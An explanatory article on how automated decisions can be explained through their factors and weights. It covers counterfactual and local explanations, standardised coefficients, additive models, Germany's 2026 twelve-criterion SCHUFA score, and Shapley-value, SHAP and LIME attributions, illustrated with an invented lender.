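# Explaining automated decisions by their factors, the weight of each, and the effect of changing them

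## What an explanation of factors and weights must tell

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use computer systems to make or recommend decisions about people. Such a system computes an output (often a score) from data about a case and turns it into a result, such as a loan or a refusal, a place on a shortlist, or a warning beside a patient's name. Some systems are short formulas that anyone can read. Others are machine-learning models with thousands or millions of numerical settings fitted to past data, and nobody can follow their calculations by eye. Researchers call such a model a black box, and they also use the term for a simple formula that its owner keeps secret.

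Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the results of automated systems understandable. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. There are many kinds of reasons, and this section deals with factors and their weights. A factor is an input, or a group of inputs, with a name people understand, such as income or missed payments. Its weight is how much it counted in the decision.

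### Three questions

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) reports an early attempt to define what such an explanation must contain. It came from a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who met more than a dozen times at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The group began with human decision-makers and found that US law is inconsistent about who has to explain a decision. For example, a judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to give its reasons. When the law does require an explanation, however, it requires much the same thing in every setting. People want to know whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome.

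From this the group drew its governing principle. An explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. In practice it should answer at least one of these questions:

1. "What were the main factors in a decision?"
2. "Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?"
3. "Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or vice versa?"

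A list of the main factors, ideally in order of significance, lets an outsider check that a custody ruling took the child's interests into account, or that a prosecution did not take race into account. Asking how changing a factor would change the decision is more useful when information can be used both properly and improperly. The group's example is race in college admissions, where the size of the factor's effect matters much more than its mere presence. Comparing cases shows whether a factor is used consistently. A bank may properly use income, even as the deciding factor, but it should not give income much more weight for one applicant than for a similar one.

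### Local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness

Doshi-Velez and Kortz turned the questions into two technical requirements. One is local explanation, which means explaining a single decision rather than the system's overall behaviour (a global explanation). The main factors can differ from person to person. Payment history may be the main reason for one refusal and low income for another. To find these factors, an investigator systematically varies the inputs of the case and sees which changes affect the outcome most. This works well with computers because they can process the same case consistently a thousand times with one entry altered.

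Counterfactual faithfulness means that the explanation must be true as a claim about cause. Someone told that income was the determining factor in a loan refusal can reasonably expect a loan if their income rises. Doshi-Velez and Kortz limit the requirement to related situations. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should also apply to a similar patient who is a little less frail, but it need not apply to a young cancer patient.

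The explanation "income was the determining factor" leaves out how much income would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example that includes the figure: the lender refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000, but would have offered it at £45,000.

### A second system that does the explaining

The Harvard group wanted regulators to treat the explanation system as distinct from the decision system. Given the inputs x of a case, the decision system makes a prediction ŷ. The explanation system produces a human-readable rule that takes the same x and makes its own prediction, ỹ. The rule is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree for x and still agree when x changes slightly.

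A tester can therefore measure faithfulness by counting how often the two predictions match, and can list the cases where they differ. Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggested that regulators could require explainability in a stated share of cases, or in certain contexts, and let a system use more complex logic in the few cases that need it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining a black box model with a second model. An explanation that matched the original everywhere would be the original, and one that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. More seriously, she argues, two models can agree on their predictions and use completely different factors. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because these factors correlate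 with race in the data, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that cites race, but that rule would misdescribe what the original model computes.

The Harvard test partly addresses this, because it compares the two systems on altered cases as well as real ones. If the tester changes only the race entry, the race-based rule changes its prediction and the original system does not, which exposes the false explanation. But the tester has to think of altering that entry and decide what counts as a "slight" change. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a three-way trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how wide a range of cases it covers and how accurate it is within that range. Someone who receives a simple approximation without being told its range may well be misled. Researchers also disagree about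 how to test faithfulness, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out.

### What can stay secret and what needs translating

Providing this information does not require examining the system's internal workings. Doshi-Velez and Kortz see no more need to trace bits through a machine than to trace signals through a person's neurons. An investigator can test whether race affected a loan decision by resubmitting the original application with only the race changed. If the outcome differs, race played a part. The company does not have to reveal any trade secrets for this test.

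The investigator needs the original inputs and a working copy of the system. Software does not keep these by default, so the designers have to plan for this and store the data from each decision. Changing an input can also fail to reveal the influence of the characteristic it records. A system can infer race, age or gender from proxies, which are inputs that carry information about another, often protected, characteristic. If it infers race from shopping patterns, for instance, it will give the same answer whatever the race entry contains.

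The group expected more difficulty in translating a system's inputs into terms people use. A loan file already lists income, but an image is a grid of pixel values, and a clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables where a doctor has one word, such as "sepsis". Designers usually train the system to translate using many examples that contain both the raw input and the human term, so somebody must know in advance which terms will matter. In a lawsuit, the relevant term often emerges only after the event, and nobody can search a data set for proxies of age if it doesn't record age. Even with the right term, the altered case can be hard to build. For example, testing whether a face-recognition lock treats men and women alike requires a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

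Awkwardly, someone has to collect data on applicants' race to check that a lender does not use it. Doshi-Velez and Kortz accept this, and want the law to allow the collection but limit the data's use to testing.

### A small lender

The running example is an invented lender, which avoids the vocabulary problem. The lender looks at three factors: income in thousands of euros a year (I), debt payments as a percentage of income (D), and the number of missed payments (M). It scores applicants in one of two ways.

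- Plain version: score = 4I − 5D − 60M.
- Rule version: the same, except that the lender subtracts the 60M only if D is above 20.

In both versions the decision threshold, the lowest score that is approved, is 0. The rule version contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. A missed payment lowers the score by 60 points or not at all, depending on debt.

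| Applicant | I | D | M | Plain score | Rule score | Decision in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 50 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 | approve |
| Anna | 40 | 22 | 1 | −10 | −10 | refuse |
| Ben | 40 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 60 | approve |

The reference applicant is there as a yardstick for the other two.

### Three things called weight

Ask how much income weighs in the plain version and there are at least three sensible replies.

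One measure of a factor's weight is its coefficient, which is how far the output moves per unit of that input in a model that adds up its inputs. In the lender's model, the coefficient for income is 4 points per thousand euros. It depends on the unit, so if the lender counts income in single euros, the coefficient drops to 0.004 even though applicants are treated the same. Comparing raw coefficients is therefore not a valid way to rank factors. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) makes this point about linear models in general.

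A contribution is the part of one case's output that an explanation assigns to one factor, measured from some baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes a natural choice for linear models, using the coefficient as the global explanation and the coefficient times the input as the local one. For someone who earns 45, the contribution is then 4 × 45 = 180 points, which implicitly takes an income of zero as the baseline. Measured from the reference applicant's income of 50, it is 4 × (45 − 50) = −20 points. Both calculations are correct, but the same income is a large help in the first and a small handicap in the second.

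A factor's contribution is measured from a baseline, a reference case or set of cases, and is hard to interpret if the baseline isn't reported. Choosing a baseline can be difficult. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a model that only accepts valid salaries. It cannot score a person with the salary removed, so the analyst has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys attribution methods, which assign each factor a contribution to one output. It lists all-zero inputs, the population average and samples from the training data among the common baselines, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

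Importance, the remaining sense, is how much a factor matters on average over many cases. Missed payments have the largest coefficient in the lender's formula, but if only one applicant in a thousand has ever missed a payment, they explain very little of who gets a loan. "On average" is itself ambiguous. One measure multiplies the coefficient by the factor's mean. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, Grömping (2007) traces it to the political scientist Christopher Achen. Most others are based on how much of the variation between cases a factor accounts for. If every applicant earned 50, income would add 200 points to everyone's score but account for none of the differences between scores. Grömping adds that the variation-based measures agree when the factors are uncorrelated and can diverge widely when they are not. In lending, factors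 will almost always be correlated; debt as a percentage of income, for example, is calculated partly from income.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what it would mean for a factor to have no importance. It might be statistically unrelated to the outcome, add no information beyond the other factors, never enter the formula, or have no causal effect. A factor can easily meet one of these definitions but not another. The invented lender's formula doesn't use postcodes, so they have no importance in it, but they will still correlate with scores if richer applicants cluster in certain districts. A competent analyst could therefore answer either yes or no when asked whether postcode "matters".

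### One case or all cases, score or decision

A factor's contribution is measured in a single case and its importance across a population, so the two can differ. Raskutti and colleagues show that a factor the model never uses is irrelevant in every case, but a factor that is irrelevant in one case may be vital in others. For an applicant whose debt payments take 10% of income, the lender's rule version does not use missed payments, but it would be wrong to tell the public that missed payments do not count. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a loan example of the converse error, in which income alone is enough to explain one applicant's result but has low relevance across the population, because the outcomes depend on interactions between factors.

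A factor can also have the largest weight in a score without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, constructed a case with three yes/no inputs, here called a, b and c, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is a + b + 10ac + 10bc, and the system approves at 1 or more. With all three present the score is 22, and a standard attribution method gives 10 of those points to c and 6 each to a and b. Yet removing c leaves a score of 2, which is still an approval. In fact c never changes the decision, because it adds points only when a or b is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1.

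Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes that fault, but it still does not tell a refused applicant what to change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club to simulate a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeds 23%. For two of the refused applicants, the attribution method ranked the same factors as most important. The researchers then searched for every minimal set of factors that would turn the refusal into an approval if average values replaced the applicant's own. One applicant had six such sets and the other had fifteen, and the only one they shared was a smaller loan.

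## Models whose weights can be read directly

Some models can be explained without a second system, because anyone who has the formula can read the weights in it. The plain version of the invented lender's model is one of these, so calculating the contribution of each of Anna's factors, measured from the reference applicant, takes three lines of arithmetic.

- Income: 4 × (40 − 50) = −40
- Debt: −5 × (22 − 20) = −10
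- Missed payments: −60 × (1 − 0) = −60

The contributions sum to −110, the difference between Anna's score of −10 and the reference score of 100. The lender can truthfully tell Anna that the missed payment counted most against her, and that without it she would have scored 50 and got the loan.

### Scorecards and logistic regression

Lenders often turn such a formula into a scorecard, a table that divides each factor into ranges and assigns points to each range. A clerk can add up the points by hand. To set the points, a developer usually fits a logistic regression on these ranges to data from past loans, then rescales its coefficients into whole numbers.

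Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as repayment. It can't add contributions directly to a probability, because the total could fall below 0 or rise above 1. It works with the odds instead, meaning the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. A 95% chance of repayment is odds of 19 to 1. The model assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs:

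ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The coefficient b₁ is the change in the log-odds when x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Each extra unit of x₁ therefore multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁.

Suppose the lender's plain score came from a logistic regression in which the log-odds of repayment equal 3 + score/50. A missed payment lowers the score by 60 points and the log-odds by 1.2, which cuts any applicant's odds to about 30% of what they were. The drop in probability, however, varies between applicants. For the reference applicant, one missed payment would lower the chance of repayment from 99.3% to 97.8%. For Anna, the chance is 98.2% without the missed payment and 94.3% with it. The statement "a missed payment lowers your chance of repaying by four percentage points" is therefore true for only some applicants, even though the model has a single coefficient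 for missed payments.

A coefficient also describes a pattern in past data, which may not be causal. When inputs are correlated, as income and debt share are, it may be unclear from the data how much of the pattern to attribute to each.

### Putting coefficients on one scale

The lender's raw coefficients cannot rank its factors, because each is in a different unit. The usual remedy is to standardise. The analyst measures each factor in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance of a case from the average. In practice this means multiplying each coefficient by its factor's standard deviation. If incomes among the lender's applicants have a standard deviation of 15, debt shares one of 8 and missed payments one of 0.5, the results are:

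| Factor | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Debt | −5 | 8 | −40 |
| Missed payments | −60 | 0.5 | −30 |

The order is now reversed, with income first and missed payments last. The new figures are the same whether the lender counts in euros or thousands of euros, but they depend on who applies. In a town where everyone earned much the same, the figure for income would shrink. A standard deviation is also an awkward unit for missed payments, which are counted in whole numbers. Standardised coefficients are a reasonable measure of importance across a given population, but they don't help Anna, who wants to know about her own case.

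### Curves in place of straight lines

A fixed coefficient implies that an extra thousand euros matters as much to someone on 120,000 as to someone on 20,000. A generalised additive model drops that assumption. It gives each factor its own curve and adds up the heights:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments)

The income curve might climb steeply up to 40 and then flatten out. A factor no longer has a single coefficient, but the model is still readable because an applicant can find their income on the horizontal axis and read off the points. A scorecard is the same kind of model, with curves that change in steps.

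The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft, is a modern way of fitting the curves. The program goes through the factors in turn, many times. At each step it builds a very small decision tree from a single factor, which slightly reduces the remaining error. At the end it adds together all the trees for income to get the income curve, and does the same for each of the other factors.

A model with one curve per factor cannot represent interactions between factors. In the lender's rule version, a missed payment subtracts 60 points if debt is above 20 and none otherwise. Suppose half of all applicants have debt above 20, and missed payments are rare and equally common in both halves. The best additive model would then subtract about 30 points per missed payment for everybody. Anna would score about 20 and get the loan, which the rule version refuses her. The curves would be easy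 to read but would misdescribe the rule for every applicant with a missed payment.

Explainable boosting machines can partly fix this problem by finding the pairs of factors that interact most strongly and adding a term for each pair. The analyst can display each term as a coloured grid, for example with debt along one side and missed payments along the other. A person can read a model with a few of these grids, but not one with dozens of them or with terms for three factors at once.

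### Germany's twelve-line credit score

SCHUFA is a private company and Germany's largest credit bureau, with data on about 68 million people. Banks, phone companies and online shops use its scores to judge whether a customer will pay. On 17 March 2026, after European court rulings had made it hard to keep its scoring secret, SCHUFA introduced a score that consumers can add up themselves. The old method used about 250 data points, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a briefing from the law firm PwC Legal. The new method assigns points to each of twelve criteria, and the total lies between 100 and 999.

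Secondary accounts of the criteria contradict one another. Huertas's list includes the consumer's age and the number of telephone contracts, neither of which appears on SCHUFA's pages. The table below uses those pages for nine criteria and *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), a consumer guide that cites SCHUFA's website as of 19 March for its list, for the other three. The twelve maximum values add up to 999.

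The third column shows the scoring for an invented consumer, Clara. She has always paid her bills and has no loans. She has had a current account with an overdraft for ten and a half years and a credit card for five and a half. Eight months ago she moved to another city and opened a second current account there. She has since ordered goods on account from two online shops, two months apart, and both checked her credit.

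| Criterion | Points | Clara | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Settled: 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. Still open: no score at all | 264 | SCHUFA |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 | 82 | SCHUFA |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | None or one: 99. Two: 71. Three: 40. Four or more: 0 | 71 | SCHUFA |
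| Time at current address | Under 7 months: 0. From 7 months: 6. Then yearly steps up to 63 at 10 years. 15 years: 75. 20 years: 94 | 6 | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest credit card | No card: 24. Under 6 months: 0. From 6 months: 14. One year: 23. Five years: 59. Ten: 74. Fifteen: 81 | 59 | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest bank contract | No contract: 18. Under 3 months: 0. From 3 months: 3. One year: 12. Four years: 23. Ten: 49. Twenty: 69 | 49 | SCHUFA |
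| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | None: 66. Three or more: 0 | 66 | Jäger |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | No loan, or at most 3 years left: 61. Over 6 years: 0 | 61 | Jäger |
| Real-estate loan, or guarantee for one | Yes: 55. No: 0 | 0 | SCHUFA |
| Identity check reported | Yes: 38. No: 0 | 38 | SCHUFA |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | No credit line, or older than 2 years: 36. Under one year: 0 | 36 | Jäger |
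| Instalment loan status | Repaid: 19. No loan: 9. Open or badly ended: 0 | 9 | SCHUFA |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | **741** | |

According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, SCHUFA rates a score from 709 to 775 as "good" and puts scores of 776 or more in the top class. Clara's score is therefore "good". If she had stayed in the flat where she had lived for eleven years, her address would be worth 63 points instead of 6, and her total would be 798, in the top class, even with the new account.

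The largest factor in Clara's score again depends on the baseline. Measured from zero, it was her clean payment record, which added 264 points. That is accurate but of little use to her, because she can't improve on it. Measured from a perfect 999, she is 258 points short, and the largest factor is her address, which accounts for 88 of them. The lack of a real-estate loan accounts for another 55 and the new account for 35.

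The table also shows oddities that a black box would have hidden. Someone without a credit card gets 24 points for this factor. With a first card they get 0, and after a year 23, so the card doesn't improve on having none until its second anniversary. Applying for it can take off another 35 points because the application counts as a bank inquiry. SCHUFA says it scores new cardholders lower because having no card carries no credit risk, while a new cardholder has yet to show that they can handle one.

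A single change can also affect several criteria. A new instalment loan affects the number of recent loans, the loan status and, if it runs for long enough, the remaining term. A consumer who wants to know what a loan would do to their score has to look up all three. Points from other criteria can't make up for an open payment default, because while one is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the inquiring company about the default.

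The published weights support practical advice. SCHUFA recommends taking one large loan over several small ones, and shopping around for an account or card within a short period, because it counts several inquiries within 28 days as one. SCHUFA says inquiries make up around 20% of the new score, down from 40% of the old score for banks. The new figure is consistent with the table, where the two inquiry criteria have a combined maximum of 216 points out of 999, or 22%.

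### Why some people still could not follow their score

Huertas reports that, by SCHUFA's own figures, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class after the change, 9% moved up, and 8% moved down, most often from "excellent" to "good". If that 8% applied to everyone on file, more than five million people would have dropped a class without having done anything.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published on 18 June by vzbv, the federation of Germany's consumer advice centres, evaluates case descriptions from March to May involving people who went to the centres. They describe particularly striking cases in detail, and the federation warns that they cannot show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population.

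One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and felt wronged by a score of 695. This was possible because none of the twelve criteria in the table records income or savings. A consumer in Saxony could not tell which factors had lowered his rating or how to raise it. Another, in Bavaria, asked SCHUFA specific questions and got a general description of the method. A 22-year-old objected that ordinary facts of being young, such as a short time at an address, counted as signs of risk.

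People can check the sum in the table, but many of the complaints vzbv collected are about something it doesn't cover. Consumers asked why their rating had fallen in March, and the table breaks down only the new score. To explain the fall, SCHUFA would have to break down the old score too. That score was never a sum of twelve readable lines, and its percentages don't convert into points. Other complaints were about whether a weight was justified. One consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have moved recently are more likely to run into payment difficulties. Publishing a weight lets the public question it, but doesn't make that answer acceptable to someone who moved for a job.

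The federation also describes people who felt forced to stay with their bank or electricity supplier for fear of losing points. This is a drawback of weights that people can act on, because anyone can improve this kind of score by not switching, whether or not that makes them more likely to pay.

A refused customer also cannot assume that the company used the new score. When it started, only about 25% of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched. SCHUFA expected about half to switch by the end of 2026 and has allowed a transition period until the end of 2028, partly because banks need their supervisor's approval. The criteria may also change, because a new section of German data protection law took effect on 20 November 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists address data among the data that scores may no longer include. If that covers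 time at an address, up to 94 of the 999 points are in doubt.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second model and wants to replace the black box with a readable model. She argues that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal of hers would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

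Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin presents a short list of rules that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check each of those facts. With a long questionnaire and a secret formula, a typing error can lengthen someone's sentence without anybody noticing.

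Rudin gives a general reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist. A finite set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are very many, at least one is likely to be simple. This makes a simple model plausible but doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem. She mostly limits her claim that simple models can be as accurate as black boxes to structured data with meaningful columns, such as income or age. Finding a simple model can take more computing and more expert time than training a black box.

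Critics usually reply that readable models are less accurate, which also harms people, because a lender with a worse model refuses more applicants who would have repaid and gives more people loans they can't afford. How much accuracy is lost depends on the readable model. In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) compared several models on the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In predicting from census data who earns more than $50,000, logistic regression reached 0.907, XGBoost, a widely used black box, 0.927, and the explainable boosting machine 0.928. On that task, a readable model limited to straight lines performed worse than the black box, but one that allowed curves and a few interactions did not. The researchers had built the explainable boosting machine themselves, though, and tested it on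 only five data sets.

The larger comparisons that followed gave mixed results. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets, with 68,500 model runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. On the 51 data sets in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), however, the strongest performers were all models whose weights nobody can read: boosted trees, combinations of neural networks and, for small data sets, large models trained in advance on other tables.

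The two results are compatible. A readable model can come close on most tables and still rank below the best models, and a small loss of accuracy may matter a great deal to a bank with millions of customers but hardly at all to a court. A lender can't learn from averages over public data sets how large its own loss would be, so it has to fit both kinds of model to its own records and compare them. This makes Rudin's milder rule easier to defend, since following it would produce those figures.

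SCHUFA says that its twelve criteria still predict defaults well and that tests by its business customers confirm this. Huertas repeats this claim but advises lenders to check whether they need extra data or their own models. Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that, in September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA also offers additional scores, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it lacks transparency, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). If Clara applies for a mortgage, the bank may therefore use a different score from the one she gets by correctly adding up her twelve lines.

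## Dividing one output among its inputs

If a model only adds up its factors, the formula and the baseline together determine each factor's contribution. When factors interact, their separate contributions are no longer certain. In the rule version of the invented lender's model, Anna loses 60 points because she has both a missed payment and a debt above 20. The formula doesn't determine how many of those points belong to the missed payment and how many to the debt.

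When one factor is changed at a time, its weight can depend on which applicant is the starting point, so this method does not give a single way to divide the score. Adding only Anna's missed payment to the reference applicant leaves the score at 100, because a debt of 20 does not trigger the rule, so the missed payment counts for 0. Removing only the missed payment from Anna raises her score from −10 to 50, so it counts for −60.

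Neither test gives contributions that add up to the difference in scores. Anna scores 110 points lower than the reference applicant, but the effects of single changes to the reference applicant total only 50 points, and those of single changes to Anna total 170. An attribution method therefore needs its own rule for dividing joint effects among the inputs.

### The Shapley value

The most studied rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among cooperating players. In an explanation, the factors take the place of the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output.

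The calculation starts with the reference applicant and changes the factors to Anna's values one at a time. Each factor gets the change in the score that results from changing it. Those amounts depend on the order of the changes, so the method averages them over every possible order.

| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | −40 | −10 | −60 |
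| Income, missed payment, debt | −40 | −70 | 0 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | −40 | −10 | −60 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | −40 | −10 | −60 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | −40 | −70 | 0 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | −40 | −70 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−40** | **−40** | **−30** |

The whole 60-point penalty goes to either debt or the missed payment, whichever comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each has an average share of 30 points. Debt also has 10 points of its own.

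The general formula for factor i among n factors is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The term v(S) is the output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in output when factor i joins S. For Anna's missed payment, there are four possible sets S. The empty set and income alone add nothing, debt alone adds 1/6 × −60 = −10, and income with debt adds 1/3 × −60 = −20, for a total of −30.

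Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the whole difference.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that have the same effect in every combination get the same amount.
- **Dummy:** a factor that never changes the output gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, so are its contributions.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which Anna's case illustrates. The difference between her and the reference applicant has three parts: −40 points that depend on income alone, −10 that depend on debt alone, and −60 that appear only when her debt and her missed payment occur together. Additivity allows the analyst to divide each part separately. The dummy axiom gives a factor no share of any part it doesn't affect, and efficiency and symmetry then require an equal split of the joint −60, so only one division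 satisfies all four axioms.

The equal split is the most debatable step, though people seem to find it natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online workers a small disease model. A patient with both fever and cough had a risk of 80, against an average of 20, and the workers had to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most popular answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, which came first in the model.

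The same paper shows why a single order is not enough. An older method for decision trees assigns credit in the order the tree tests the inputs. In the first disease model, only patients with both symptoms are at risk, and the older method gives cough 40 of the 60 points. A second model adds 10 points of risk for anyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, but because this tree tests for it first, the older method reduces its contribution to 25. Under the Shapley value, cough's contribution rises from 30 to 35.

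Anna's missed payment contributed −60 in the plain version, where it was the largest factor, but contributes −30 in the rule version, where it is the smallest. Yet both versions give her the same score, and in both she would score 50 without the missed payment. If the lender told her that the missed payment lowered her score by 30 points, she would reasonably but wrongly conclude that she would have scored 20 without it.

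Lundberg and colleagues offer a fuller account, which they call SHAP interaction values, that separates the effect of each factor alone from the joint effect of each pair. For Anna, the values are −40 for income, −10 for debt, 0 for the missed payment, and −60 for debt and the missed payment together. This is much closer to the lender's formula, but the list grows quickly, since a model with 20 factors has 190 pairs.

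### SHAP: estimating the values

With three factors, the lender needs to score only eight combinations of Anna's values and the baseline's. Each extra factor doubles that number, so 20 factors require more than a million model runs for one applicant. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible with more than 20 factors. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped several existing shortcuts and some new ones under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

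SHAP takes a model, the case to explain and usually a set of reference cases, called the background data. It assigns each factor a contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the background data.

The simplest estimator samples orders:

1. Draw a random order of the factors and a random reference case.
2. Switch the factors one by one from the reference case's values to the applicant's, running the model after each switch.
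3. Record the change that each switch makes.
4. Repeat many times and average the changes for each factor.

The estimates are correct on average, but they are noisy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP reaches the same values by regression. It creates mixed cases in which some factors have the applicant's values and the rest come from the background data, and runs the model on each. It then fits a formula that adds a separate fixed amount for each factor switched to the applicant's value. The regression gives most weight to mixed cases with very few or nearly all factors switched, and the formula must exactly match the baseline output and the model's output for the applicant. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the fitted amounts equal the Shapley values.

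Anna's six mixed cases all have the same weight, and the fit again gives −40, −40 and −30. The fitted formula can still be wrong for a mixed case. For example, it predicts 70 for the reference applicant with one missed payment, but the true score is 100.

Users have to choose how many mixed cases to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) used 1,024 combinations per explanation. That covered every combination for data sets with up to ten factors, but a well-known German credit data set has 16 factors and therefore 65,536 combinations. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Kernel SHAP and order sampling were among the four most accurate estimators, and improves on both by adding interactions between factors to the regression.

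Decision trees allow an exact answer. A tree sends each applicant through a series of yes/no questions to an end point, or leaf, with a number on it. A boosted-tree model adds up the numbers from many trees, so the program can explain each tree separately. Tree SHAP, the method of Lundberg and colleagues, goes down each tree once and keeps track of what share of all factor combinations would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to run the combinations one by one. They report that it takes 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction by a model with 100 inputs and 1,000 trees, each ten questions deep.

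Lundberg and Lee also proved that any explanation that adds up one amount per factor must use Shapley values if it is to match the output, give nothing to absent factors, and never lower a factor's contribution when the model changes so that the factor counts for more. The proof assumes that somebody has already decided what the model's output is when a factor is "absent", and most disputes about SHAP concern that decision.

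### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is slightly older. It needs only the ability to run the model, and it gives up exact addition in exchange for a simple description of how the model behaves near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case in readable parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
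2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where the width σ sets how fast it shrinks.
4. Choose a small number of parts, K, that predict the model's outputs well.
5. Fit a weighted sum of those K parts to the outputs.

The output is a short list of signed weights. For a diagnosis of flu, sneezing and headache might count in favour and the absence of fatigue against.

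The lists can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new examples from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", so there is no reason to expect it to work on ordinary prose. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

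The user chooses the parts, the measure of distance, the width, the number of copies and K, and each choice can change the answer. The width matters most when factors interact, as in Anna's case. "Removing" a factor here means giving it the reference applicant's value. With three factors, the analyst can use all eight combinations.

| Weight of a copy for each factor changed | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
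|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | −40 | −40 | −30 |
| Falls to a quarter | −40 | −58 | −48 |
| Falls to a hundredth | −40 | −69 | −59 |

For this formula, a very wide neighbourhood happens to reproduce the Shapley values. With a very narrow one, the weights approach the effects of changing one of Anna's factors alone, which are 70 points for debt and 60 for the missed payment. None of the rows is wrong, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how large a neighbourhood it describes. The weights also needn't add up to the 110-point difference. In the middle row they add up to −146, and the fitted formula gives Anna −7.6 instead of −10.

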